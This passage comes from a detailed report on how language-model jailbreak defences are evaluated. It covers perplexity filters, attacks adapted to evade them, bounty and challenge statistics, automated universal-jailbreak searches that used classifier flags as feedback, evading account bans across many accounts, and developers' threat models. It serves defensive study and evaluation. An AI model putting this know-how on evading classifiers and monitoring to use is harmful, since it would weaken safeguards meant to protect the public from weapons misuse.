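(1/P<sub>1</sub> × 1/P<sub>2</sub> × … × 1/P<sub>7</sub>)<sup>1/7</sup>.

A text's perplexity is higher when its pairs are less probable. If each pair has a probability of 1 in 1,000, for example, the perplexity is 1,000. An attack is allowed only if its perplexity stays below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. The threat model also includes a system prompt that tells the model to be safe, and counts the computing operations needed to find each attack.

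The limit stopped the strongest attack almost completely, because that attack adds strings of gibberish. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted the attack to use only pairs that the limit allows. Averaged over ten models, the original attack succeeded 89% of the time without the limit, and the adapted attack succeeded 82% of the time with it. Attacks designed from the start to read naturally succeeded far less often. Testing only the original attack would have made the limit look nearly perfect.

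A stricter limit works better. On Llama 2 7B, rejecting about 5% of ordinary text instead of 0.1% cut the adapted attack's success rate from about 62% to roughly 25%, but few companies could refuse that many harmless messages.

The limit also excludes attackers it shouldn't. Boreiko and colleagues translated harmful requests into other languages, and their filter rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, but only 0.3% of the English originals. The threat model therefore leaves out most attackers who write in normal Finnish, and probably many who write in cipher. The test covers only a single message and reply, so it also leaves out attacks that build up over a conversation. The limit applies to the prompt, so it doesn't restrict how the attacker may ask the model to disguise its answer.

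Limits on the attacker's computation can be misleading too. Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses a language model to measure perplexity. The adapted attack succeeded equally often against both, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the second. Under a low enough limit, the second filter would have looked stronger only because the attack ran out of computation. They regard this as false security. A company that only needs to make attacks computationally demanding might reasonably disagree, but it should then report the computation required as well as the success rate.

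### Does anyone like the strong attacker exist?

The main reason to assume a strong attacker is that past defences have looked nearly perfect until someone tried to break them. A company that tests against weak attackers may not learn how weak they were until after it releases the model.

Critics reply that such tests measure attacks that nobody outside research carries out. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) points out that after a decade of research on adversarial images, there were still no documented cases of criminals causing harm in a working system with the gradient-based kind, which requires calculations on a model's internals. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) similarly bases its threat model on the attacker's costs, because most attacks on machine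 learning systems use primitive techniques.

This is a strong objection to assuming that attackers have a model's weights and will run long calculations on them, but a much weaker one to adaptive testing. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text. In their comparison, people typing into a web page succeeded in every case. Their automated search didn't appear to find any completely new strategy. It went through familiar tricks until one worked, which a patient person could also do.

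Attackers may also use primitive techniques because these still work. Timm and colleagues found many universal jailbreaks for two leading models by randomly combining known techniques. An attacker targeting those models has no reason to try anything more sophisticated. If developers fixed these weaknesses, the remaining attackers would be those willing to put in more effort, and evaluators who relied on data from past attacks could underestimate them.

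The critics are right that testing against a strong attacker is a poor way to measure everyday misuse. A company that wants to know how many of its users get harmful answers should test the attacks those users try, weighted by how often they try them. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But if one successful jailbreak could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, the average user matters much less than the most capable person likely to try.

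### Can experts pass their attacks on to novices?

Defenders of the strong assumption also reply to critics that the relevant attacker may be a novice using an expert's prompt, since many people could use a jailbreak that somebody else has found, even if few could discover a good one themselves.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested came from experienced red teamers, and finding them took expertise. But each one works as a fixed template, so applying it to a new question requires no skill and no second language model. Some templates also need an encoding step, which a simple program can do.

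*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) studies a novice who has a large collection of known jailbreaks but doesn't know which to use. Their program tries jailbreaks from a set of 70 and gradually favours the ones that work. Its average success rate over 15 open-weight models reached as high as 97%. A language model can also rewrite a novice's question in technical language, and the more technical questions succeeded more often.

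But this novice had a lot of help. The program learned from about 9,000 harmful questions, with another model judging the answers, and a company would presumably notice someone sending them all to its chatbot. The main experiments also ran the attacks on the models directly, with no output classifier, so they support the claim that novices can choose well among known jailbreaks for an unguarded model but provide little evidence about a guarded one.

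Jailbreaks also stop working. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques they collected because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts in circulation. The underlying idea often still works, but a novice who can only copy and paste may not be able to write a new prompt that uses it.

Attacks also don't always work on other systems. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model and tried each once on Llama behind the same defence. Only 7% succeeded. This low success rate matters less if the novice attacks the same model as the expert did. Even then, an attack may need adjusting for each new question, as it did in Anthropic's public challenge.

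The reply is therefore convincing for a universal jailbreak that needs no adjustment and that the developer hasn't yet discovered, but less so for an attack that an expert spent hours adjusting to answer one question. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) draws a similar distinction when it discusses what evaluators should publish, between releasing a finding that merely documents a weakness and releasing one that substantially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

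A threat model can allow for this by describing the person who finds the attack separately from the person who uses it. Evaluators could give experts full knowledge of the defence, then hand their attacks to novices and count how many new questions the novices get answered. None of these studies tried that, so we can still largely only guess how much expertise a finished jailbreak can replace.

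## What does a long run of failed attacks show?

If novices can use a jailbreak that an expert has found, how well a defence protects depends largely on how much work the expert had to do. Developers therefore often report how many hours or queries people spent attacking a defence with few or no successes. However, a handful of successes leaves a lot of uncertainty about how much effort a successful attack takes, and an attacker who fails 100,000 times may still eventually succeed completely.

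### Hours, queries and time to first success

Hours are a natural measure of human effort, but evaluators usually have to get them from red teamers' reports or infer them from usage logs. Queries are easier to count, but a prompt that took a day to plan counts the same as a quick rewording. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) adds that two attacks with the same number of responses can need very different amounts of computation, because some attacks use extra models or long calculations to write each prompt.

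Evaluators can also count the attempts before the first success. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) did this for a public prompt injection competition. Teams needed 89 submissions on average to beat a text classifier and 506 to beat a language model acting as a judge. In both cases, the spread across teams was larger than the average.

These averages include only teams that succeeded, which can make a strong defence look weak. Suppose all 100 teams beat one defence after about 100 tries each, but only one team beats a second defence, after 50 tries. The second defence has the lower average, even though it stopped 99 teams.

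A discovery curve avoids this problem by including the failures in the total. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illegal tasks, tries a series of strategies on each task and plots the share of tasks on which at least one has worked so far. The area under the curve is larger when successes come earlier. Suppose ten strategies break two systems on half the tasks, but all the successes come with the first strategy for one system and with the tenth for the other. Adding up the ten shares gives 5 for the first system and 0.5 for the second.

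### Twenty-one serious vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues mainly report successes per query, because their four systems received different amounts of red teaming. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The last column of the table is a new calculation from their published counts.

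| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Each interval contains the true rates reasonably compatible with the count, assuming vulnerabilities are rare, independent events (a Poisson distribution). The production system's rate looks nearly four times lower than the older system's, but its interval is wide enough to include rates higher than the older system's.

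Two systems can differ in robustness even if their intervals overlap, so it's better to compare them directly. If the older and production systems were equally robust, the production system would still account for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time, because it received fewer queries. The result is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together. Participants found 8 vulnerabilities in them in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally robust, a split of vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the newer three would happen by chance about 4.5% of the time. Both calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because one skilled participant may find several related vulnerabilities.

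Discovery times are inconclusive. Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions, and red teamers reported that these took an average of 27 hours each. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The two-stage system's average of 33 hours covers all five serious vulnerabilities, so it isn't comparable with the other two figures.

The one attack found on the production system took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues note that this was the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems, but a minimum tends to be higher when there are fewer finds. If discovery times were exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 finds would take a little over two hours on average, while a single find would take 30.

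Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system. One find in that time is compatible with a true average of about 310 to 69,000 hours per find.

### Who was searching, and on what terms

Participants in the bounty programme sent the two-stage system 569,000 queries, and no single jailbreak got it to answer all the questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for this system. The long run of failures therefore showed only what the participants could do in the time they chose to spend.

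Anthropic's January 2026 summary says that no red teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the production system. It also calls 0.005 per thousand queries a "detection rate", which is confusing because the figure measures how often people found vulnerabilities, not the share of harmful outputs the classifier flags.

The tests also differed in which model the classifiers guarded. The older classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the two-stage system guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

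The change in bounty terms may have mattered more. Before the two-stage test, Anthropic stopped deducting participants' queries from a limited supply of credits. Without that limit, participants may send ten rewordings where they once sent one. If they found the same vulnerabilities with twice as many queries, the number of vulnerabilities per query would halve even if the classifier had not improved.

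Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that got answers to fewer questions. The smaller rewards gave participants less reason to report an attack that worked on six of the eight questions, though such an attack still counts as a high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic also helped the attackers by giving them sample questions with grading rubrics and a bonus for more detailed answers. It replaced four of the eight questions, which could have made the task easier or harder.

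Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who were using the free access for something other than attacks. This is sensible, but it could also exclude a careful attacker who rarely triggered the classifier. For these reasons, it would be hard to say how much of the drop in the rate came from better classifiers even if the counts had been large enough to rule out chance.

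### What repetition does to a small chance

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>.

Sharma and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.5% per attempt with both classifiers in place. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 63%.

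Repeated attempts also shrink the apparent difference between systems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, estimates the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, the estimate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Over 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 94% for Astra and almost 100% for Neon.

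However, real attempts are not independent. The table shows three ways an average success rate of 0.5% could arise and, for each, the chance that someone who keeps trying the same randomly chosen request eventually succeeds.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% on every request | 0.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% on half of requests, zero on the rest | 0.5% | 43% | 50% |
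| 100% on one request in 200, zero on the rest | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

An evaluator can't determine from a single average which row applies. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a less extreme version of this pattern in repeated attempts at maths problems and jailbreaks. For any one prompt, the chance of at least one success approached certainty exponentially fast as the attempts increased. The average over all prompts improved much more slowly, following a power law, because the prompts differed so much in difficulty.

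An attacker's chance of success also depends on whether they need an answer to one particular request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) separates repeated attempts on one request from attempts that each use a new, randomly chosen request. With a new request each time, all three rows of the table give a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer therefore has a much better chance than one who needs the answer to a specific question.

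These examples assume that the attacker learns nothing. People who change their approach after each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because they can use what they learned from 99 failures in their hundredth attempt. Assigning each of the production system's 198,000 queries a 1-in-198,000 chance of succeeding makes little sense. The person who broke the system spent 30 hours on it, and many of their queries were presumably steps towards the final attack.

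### Five days without a success

Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 shows how much the length of a test can matter. Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons and try to get detailed answers to eight questions. Over a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak was borderline because it needed changes for some questions and the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

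All four successes came in the last two days of the challenge, so if it had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that the system withstood everyone who tried to break it. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of all four coming that late would have been less than 1%. They may have come late partly because Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, but participants were probably mostly building on what they had learned earlier in the week.

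If the production system were as easy to break as the one in the challenge, with one universal jailbreak per 300,000 attempts on average, there would still be a 52% chance of finding none in 198,000 attempts, which is the production system's record. This comparison is rough because the two tests weren't equally hard. Participants in the challenge could check their answers with an automated grader, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

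The grader also made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. It regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, because a wrong verdict could have hidden another complete success.

### A price for finding a jailbreak

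Timm and colleagues tested combinations of known jailbreak techniques and measured the effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by their organisation, the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

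The "rule of three" can produce such a figure from a test with no successes. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failed combinations, for example, at most about 0.3% of combinations are likely to work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing each combination gives a minimum price.

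Timm and colleagues also corrected for jailbreaks that were nearly the same. Ten small variations on one technique don't make a model as easy to break as ten separate weaknesses do, because a random search is less likely to find any of the variations.

The cost of finding a jailbreak depends heavily on how the attacker searches. If the attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops those that work on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred, a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons costs an estimated $307 to find on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who runs the full test on every combination would pay about $3,300. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

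The $14,000 minimum applies only to this kind of search, and an attack that adjusts to the target's responses may be much cheaper.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers after about 660,000 queries, which cost $330. The attack's only feedback was whether the classifier had flagged each query.

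A defence can fail completely even when the success rate per query is very low, because the attacker needs to find a jailbreak only once. One success in 660,000 queries is 0.0015 per thousand, less than a third of the production system's rate and lower than the rate for any of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. But the attacker ended up with a jailbreak that worked on new questions, and Anthropic confirmed that it would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme.

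The attacked version dates from November 2025, before the production system's trial on real traffic began, so this doesn't show that the production system would have failed the same way.

### The labour behind a $330 attack

The $330 covers the queries but not the months spent developing the attack. UK AISI says that even a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to resist people with less skill, money and time.

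The institute also ran the attack on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned long before the search finished. Both companies have since introduced measures against this attack.

These are good reasons to doubt that a novice could have done the same thing, but weaker reasons to doubt that a well-funded group could. The months of research also don't have to be repeated for every attack. To reduce that risk, the institute withheld some details of the algorithm and didn't publish its code or the jailbreaks it found.

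### How bans change the threat model

An attacker can learn from each flag without penalty unless flagged accounts can be banned. When they can, each flag brings an account closer to a ban, so the number of accounts an attacker can obtain matters as much as the number of queries they can afford.

If a search triggers 300,000 flags and the company bans each account after 50, the attacker needs 6,000 accounts. At $5 each to set up, they would cost $30,000, about 90 times as much as the queries in the institute's attack. That would stop most individuals but might not stop an organisation like those in the distillation case, which Anthropic accused of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

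A strict rule would also ban innocent people, because false alarms aren't spread evenly among users. Sharma and colleagues' later system wrongly flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions. At that rate, a student would reach 50 flags after about 190 questions.

UK AISI recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Thousands of slightly different queries, most of them flagged, are much more suspicious than any single query. If the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts, the company has to compare accounts too.

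Bans and monitoring work best while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak, because someone who already has one can use it from a new account and may trigger no flags. The company's best chance is therefore to notice the search and update the classifier before the attacker finishes. In the public challenge, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the week so that participants could keep working on the same target. It says that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix the weaknesses those users found.

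An evaluation that bans its red teamers after 50 flags would be closer to real conditions, but it might end before anyone learned where the classifier was weak. Evaluators can instead let the red teamers continue and record how many flags each successful attack caused, and when. They can then work out how many accounts each attack would have needed under different ban rules, and whether the company would have had time to respond.

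Anthropic has at least made monitoring part of its continuing bounty programme. It closed an earlier bounty in May 2025 and, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. The aims listed in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* include finding universal jailbreaks in deployed systems and testing whether Anthropic's monitoring can detect vulnerabilities. An attack reported through that programme could therefore count as a failure of the classifier but a success for the monitoring, if Anthropic noticed it before the participant reported it.

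## How do developers and government testers justify their threat models?

A jailbreak that takes an expert 30 hours to find may be out of reach for most novices but easy for a well-funded group. Whether a defence is strong enough therefore depends on which attackers matter. Developers and evaluators justify their choice of attackers in three main ways: they assume the worst case, trace a particular path to serious harm, or estimate the resources an attack would require.

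### Assuming that everything fails

Researchers like to test against strong attackers partly because a defence that holds against someone with full knowledge and unlimited time also holds against everyone weaker. Testers who assume this worst case don't have to guess what real attackers are like. But no current classifier would pass such a test. When the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic replied that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible yet for any developer. A test that every system fails can't help a company decide which one to release.

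Worst-case reasoning works better for less capable models. The developer assumes that every safeguard fails and asks how much harm the unguarded model could do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe because of what it can't do. If the model can't help much with a weapon, the classifier's quality hardly matters. Once the model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs a different safety case that depends on the safeguards.

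Anthropic uses both kinds of argument in its February 2026 Risk Report. It argues that less capable models such as Claude Sonnet 4 add little catastrophic risk even if attackers have full access to them. Part of the evidence is a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, those who also had Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored 42%, and those who had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic's threshold for requiring stronger safeguards was 2.8 times the internet-only score. Sonnet 4 reached 1.7 times and Opus 4 about 2.5 times, both below the threshold, but Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 anyway because it couldn't rule out the danger.

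This argument can be no stronger than the capability test it relies on. Two days of planning is a poor proxy for months of laboratory work, and Anthropic admits that it's hard to infer from such results how much a model would help a real attacker.

### Following one path to harm

A developer can instead describe the people it worries about and the steps they would have to take, then test whether the safeguards make those steps harder. This connects the test to the harm the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

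*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this approach for an imaginary developer. The group included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The attacker in their threat model is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

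Experts first write a set of harmful requests representing what the novice would need to ask. Red teamers, who should be more competent than the novice on average, then try to get answers. The developer records how many requests each red teamer has gotten fulfilled after each hour of work. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unguarded model's.

They also have a way to account for bans during a red-teaming test. The developer leaves the red teamers' accounts open, but tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their record. A separate team determines how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

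The developer then puts the results into an "uplift model", along with estimates of how much time novices would spend and how their chance of success grows with time. In the invented example below, 100 novices a year try to build a weapon, and getting past the safeguards takes two months.

| Time the novice will spend | Number of novices | Success without AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with guarded AI |
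|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 15 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5 | 1% | 4% | 3.5% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.065** | **0.43** | **0.19** |

Releasing the unguarded model adds 0.365 expected successes a year, and releasing the guarded one adds 0.125. The safeguards therefore remove about two thirds of the added risk. The remaining risk comes entirely from the five most patient novices. If there were ten such novices, it would double to 0.25, even with the same classifier and red-team results.

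Red teaming can't show how many patient novices there are. Clymer and colleagues would estimate such numbers partly by surveying experts, who don't have much data either. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic concluded that it couldn't estimate the risk with any confidence, so it set a qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting "significant obstacles" in them.

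Such a standard is honest about the uncertainty, but it's hard to show that a company has failed to meet it. The numbers in an uplift model may be wrong, but critics can at least say which ones they dispute and recalculate the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers have started exploring ways to turn safeguard tests into estimates of the remaining risk.

The main objection to this approach is that harm may come by a path nobody modelled. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes the premise that the AI system can increase the risk in question only by helping novices along the chosen pathway. This premise leaves experts and organised groups out of the analysis. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raises a similar objection about AI systems that cause harm on their own. Anthropic listed eight ways this could happen and argued that each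 was unlikely, but Mowshowitz replied that this doesn't rule out ways not on the list.

Clymer and colleagues also require their developer to estimate the risk if its safeguards suddenly stopped working during the month it needs to respond to a new threat, which gives some protection against surprises. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the work, says that other developers may need stricter thresholds or have to consider different attackers.

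### Putting a price on an attack

A developer can measure how much work a successful attack takes instead of estimating how many dangerous people there are. Anthropic used this reasoning in June 2026, when it said it had aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or a great deal of work to produce. OpenAI similarly aims to make universal jailbreaks take considerable time and effort to find.

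Developers can at least measure the effort a jailbreak takes. In Anthropic's public challenge, the participants who got answers to all eight questions took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Anthropic calculated that its top bounty of $26,000 would pay a skilled red teamer $520 an hour for 50 hours of work.

A developer that offers a bounty for jailbreaks has to compete with other buyers, since a person who finds one could sell it to criminals instead. The novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has almost $30,000 and could have outbid Anthropic's earlier bounty by spending nearly all of it. By February 2026, Anthropic was offering up to $45,000, which is more than the novice has. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that developers buy jailbreaks on the black market when a novice could afford them.

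However, testers can measure only the effort required by the easiest jailbreak method anyone has tried, and that effort can fall quickly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated red-teaming system with bounties the company ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

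An estimate based on human effort would therefore be far too high for an attacker with a similar system. Anthropic didn't publish how much computing power the attacks used, and its system may have benefited from inside knowledge of the classifiers, so it's unclear how soon an outsider could do the same. The company also says it can't guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

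Estimates of the money and time needed to break a safeguard also mean little without an attacker who might spend that much. Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes breaking its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which would be reassuring against a casual attacker but less so against an intelligence agency. Such estimates are most useful as part of a risk pathway, where the developer can compare them with a particular attacker's budget and patience.

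### What the published threat models assume

The table compares three sets of assumptions. The middle column comes from the example safety case, which no company has to follow.

| | Anthropic on biological weapons | Clymer and colleagues | Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill** | Basic technical background | Little or no relevant experience | Considers whether outputs help experts or only novices, and scores jailbreaking skill separately |
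| **Money** | No figure published | Less than $30,000 | Not one of the criteria |
| **Time** | Weeks to months, with dozens of queries | More than two weeks | A jailbreak scores higher if it takes less effort to use |
| **Success** | Detailed, accurate answers to most questions in the domain | Requests fulfilled, graded against an unguarded model | A jailbreak scores higher if it works on more tasks |
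| **Baseline** | Tools available in 2023 | The same world without the AI system | Tools available at the time of assessment |

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background.

A jailbreak's severity depends on the baseline, meaning what other tools can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe, because no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

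That makes sense for a flaw that people have had years to fix. It's more troubling when the other tools are also AI models. If each company compares its model with its competitors' models, all the models could become more dangerous while each new jailbreak looked minor. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, avoids this but holds a company responsible for help that attackers could now get elsewhere. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic considers both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if all developers behaved as it does. It calls both "very low but not negligible".

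The threat model also determines which block rates a developer finds acceptable. Before it released Opus 4, Anthropic tested its classifiers on several sets of biology questions. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of WMDP, 72.3% of a virology test called VCT, and 100% of the questions from an internal trial about planning an attack. Anthropic didn't expect to block everything in the first two sets, because their creators had left out the most hazardous questions. A rate of 64.6% on WMDP may therefore be fine, while 95% on the internal set might have been a serious problem.

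The 2025 report also describes seven ways an attacker might get sustained help. The attacker could use a publicly known universal jailbreak, find one themselves, or get a private one from somebody else. They could exploit an exemption for trusted users, steal the model, or use a copy somebody else stole. They could also ask harmless-looking questions that add up to something dangerous. Anthropic considers the public jailbreak the most likely and the other six unlikely.

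The developer expected that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, because it could detect and block them quickly. In one test, it trained a classifier on variations of known attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though evaluating and deploying it could take days.

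One day in five to ten still means three to six days in a 30-day month. If a novice needs advice throughout a project, repeated interruptions could ruin the project. But a novice could save up dozens of questions and ask them all on one of those days. The estimate is therefore reassuring only if attackers need help over weeks or months, as Anthropic assumes.

Anthropic also has to notice the jailbreaks. In 2025 it planned to do this partly by running slower, more accurate classifiers on stored conversations. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. It now seems to rely more on people reporting jailbreaks through the bounty programme and on firms that watch criminal forums. Neither is likely to reveal a jailbreak that one person finds and keeps secret.

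Some of the other assumptions look weaker now. Anthropic considered harm from harmless-looking questions unlikely because it had designed the classifiers to block such attempts. But the fine-tuning attack by Kaunismaa and colleagues has since succeeded against a similar system, using only permitted answers. None of the seven routes includes decoding an answer afterwards, which an attacker using a jailbreak could also do.

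The 2025 report also cited evidence that jailbreaks make answers worse as partial reassurance. Zhu and colleagues now advise developers not to rely on this effect. Even in the report's own results, successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 on one of the eight questions, compared with 4.4 for an unguarded model.

### Who can check the assumptions

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent, ideally including which attackers they considered and what they assumed. It also recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or assess the evidence the developer gathered, and that developers share their reasoning with relevant outsiders for criticism. The institute sees value in publishing a version of that reasoning, redacted if necessary.

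Anthropic consulted outside experts about its biological threat models, including some from the consulting firm Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its 2025 report lists the company's own requirement to "make a compelling case" that it has mapped the threats well enough, but the only evidence it gives is one line stating that the details are internal. Anthropic has a good reason to keep them secret, since a list of the most promising ways to make a biological weapon would help people who want to make one, but the secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether the case is compelling.

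The company can also change the standards it has to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out when its models need stronger protections, changed four times between April and July 2026. One change revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said the revised threshold would more closely match the threat it was worried about. Mowshowitz worries that the new threshold depends only on whether AI can replace scarce human experts and leaves out other routes.

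Other changes made outside review easier. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, can now request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Public reports must show where the company has removed material. Mowshowitz notes that the trust didn't request a review of the August 2026 report.

The policy also lets different reviewers examine different sections, as long as someone sees every section. This limits how many people know the most sensitive details, but a reviewer might then see the threat model without the evidence about the classifiers, or the reverse. A reviewer needs both to judge whether the red team was a good substitute for the expected attacker.

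Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped it test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. In its post announcing the model's return, Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, consider the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", though this is the company's account of the government's opinion. The government wasn't very open about its own threat model either. According to Anthropic, the letter that restricted Fable 5 gave no specific details of the security concern.

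Outside evaluators got much more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff members from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within agreed scopes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

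Access like this could let outsiders check a threat model without making it public. It will help with biological classifiers only if the evaluators have the time and expertise to examine them, and if that work is within their scope. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access, including who should pay for it.

Evaluators with inside access may also find users the threat model left out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' conversations bypassed the biological classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August. The published part of its February report described other exemptions, including up to 10,000 for one life sciences company, but didn't mention the contractors. Most of the contractors were presumably doing ordinary work, but a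 block rate measured on the public system doesn't apply to them or to the other exempt users.

Developers can also compare their assumptions with the attackers they catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some involving biological misuse. Developers can learn from such cases that a threat model is too narrow, but not that it is broad enough, because the most careful attackers are the least likely to be caught.

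### One result and four attackers

Suppose a developer announces that its system blocks 99% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Evaluators tried each of 100 published jailbreaks on the same 100 harmful questions, for a total of 10,000 attempts. A judge read the answers as delivered and found 100 harmful ones. The developer counts the other 9,900 as blocked.

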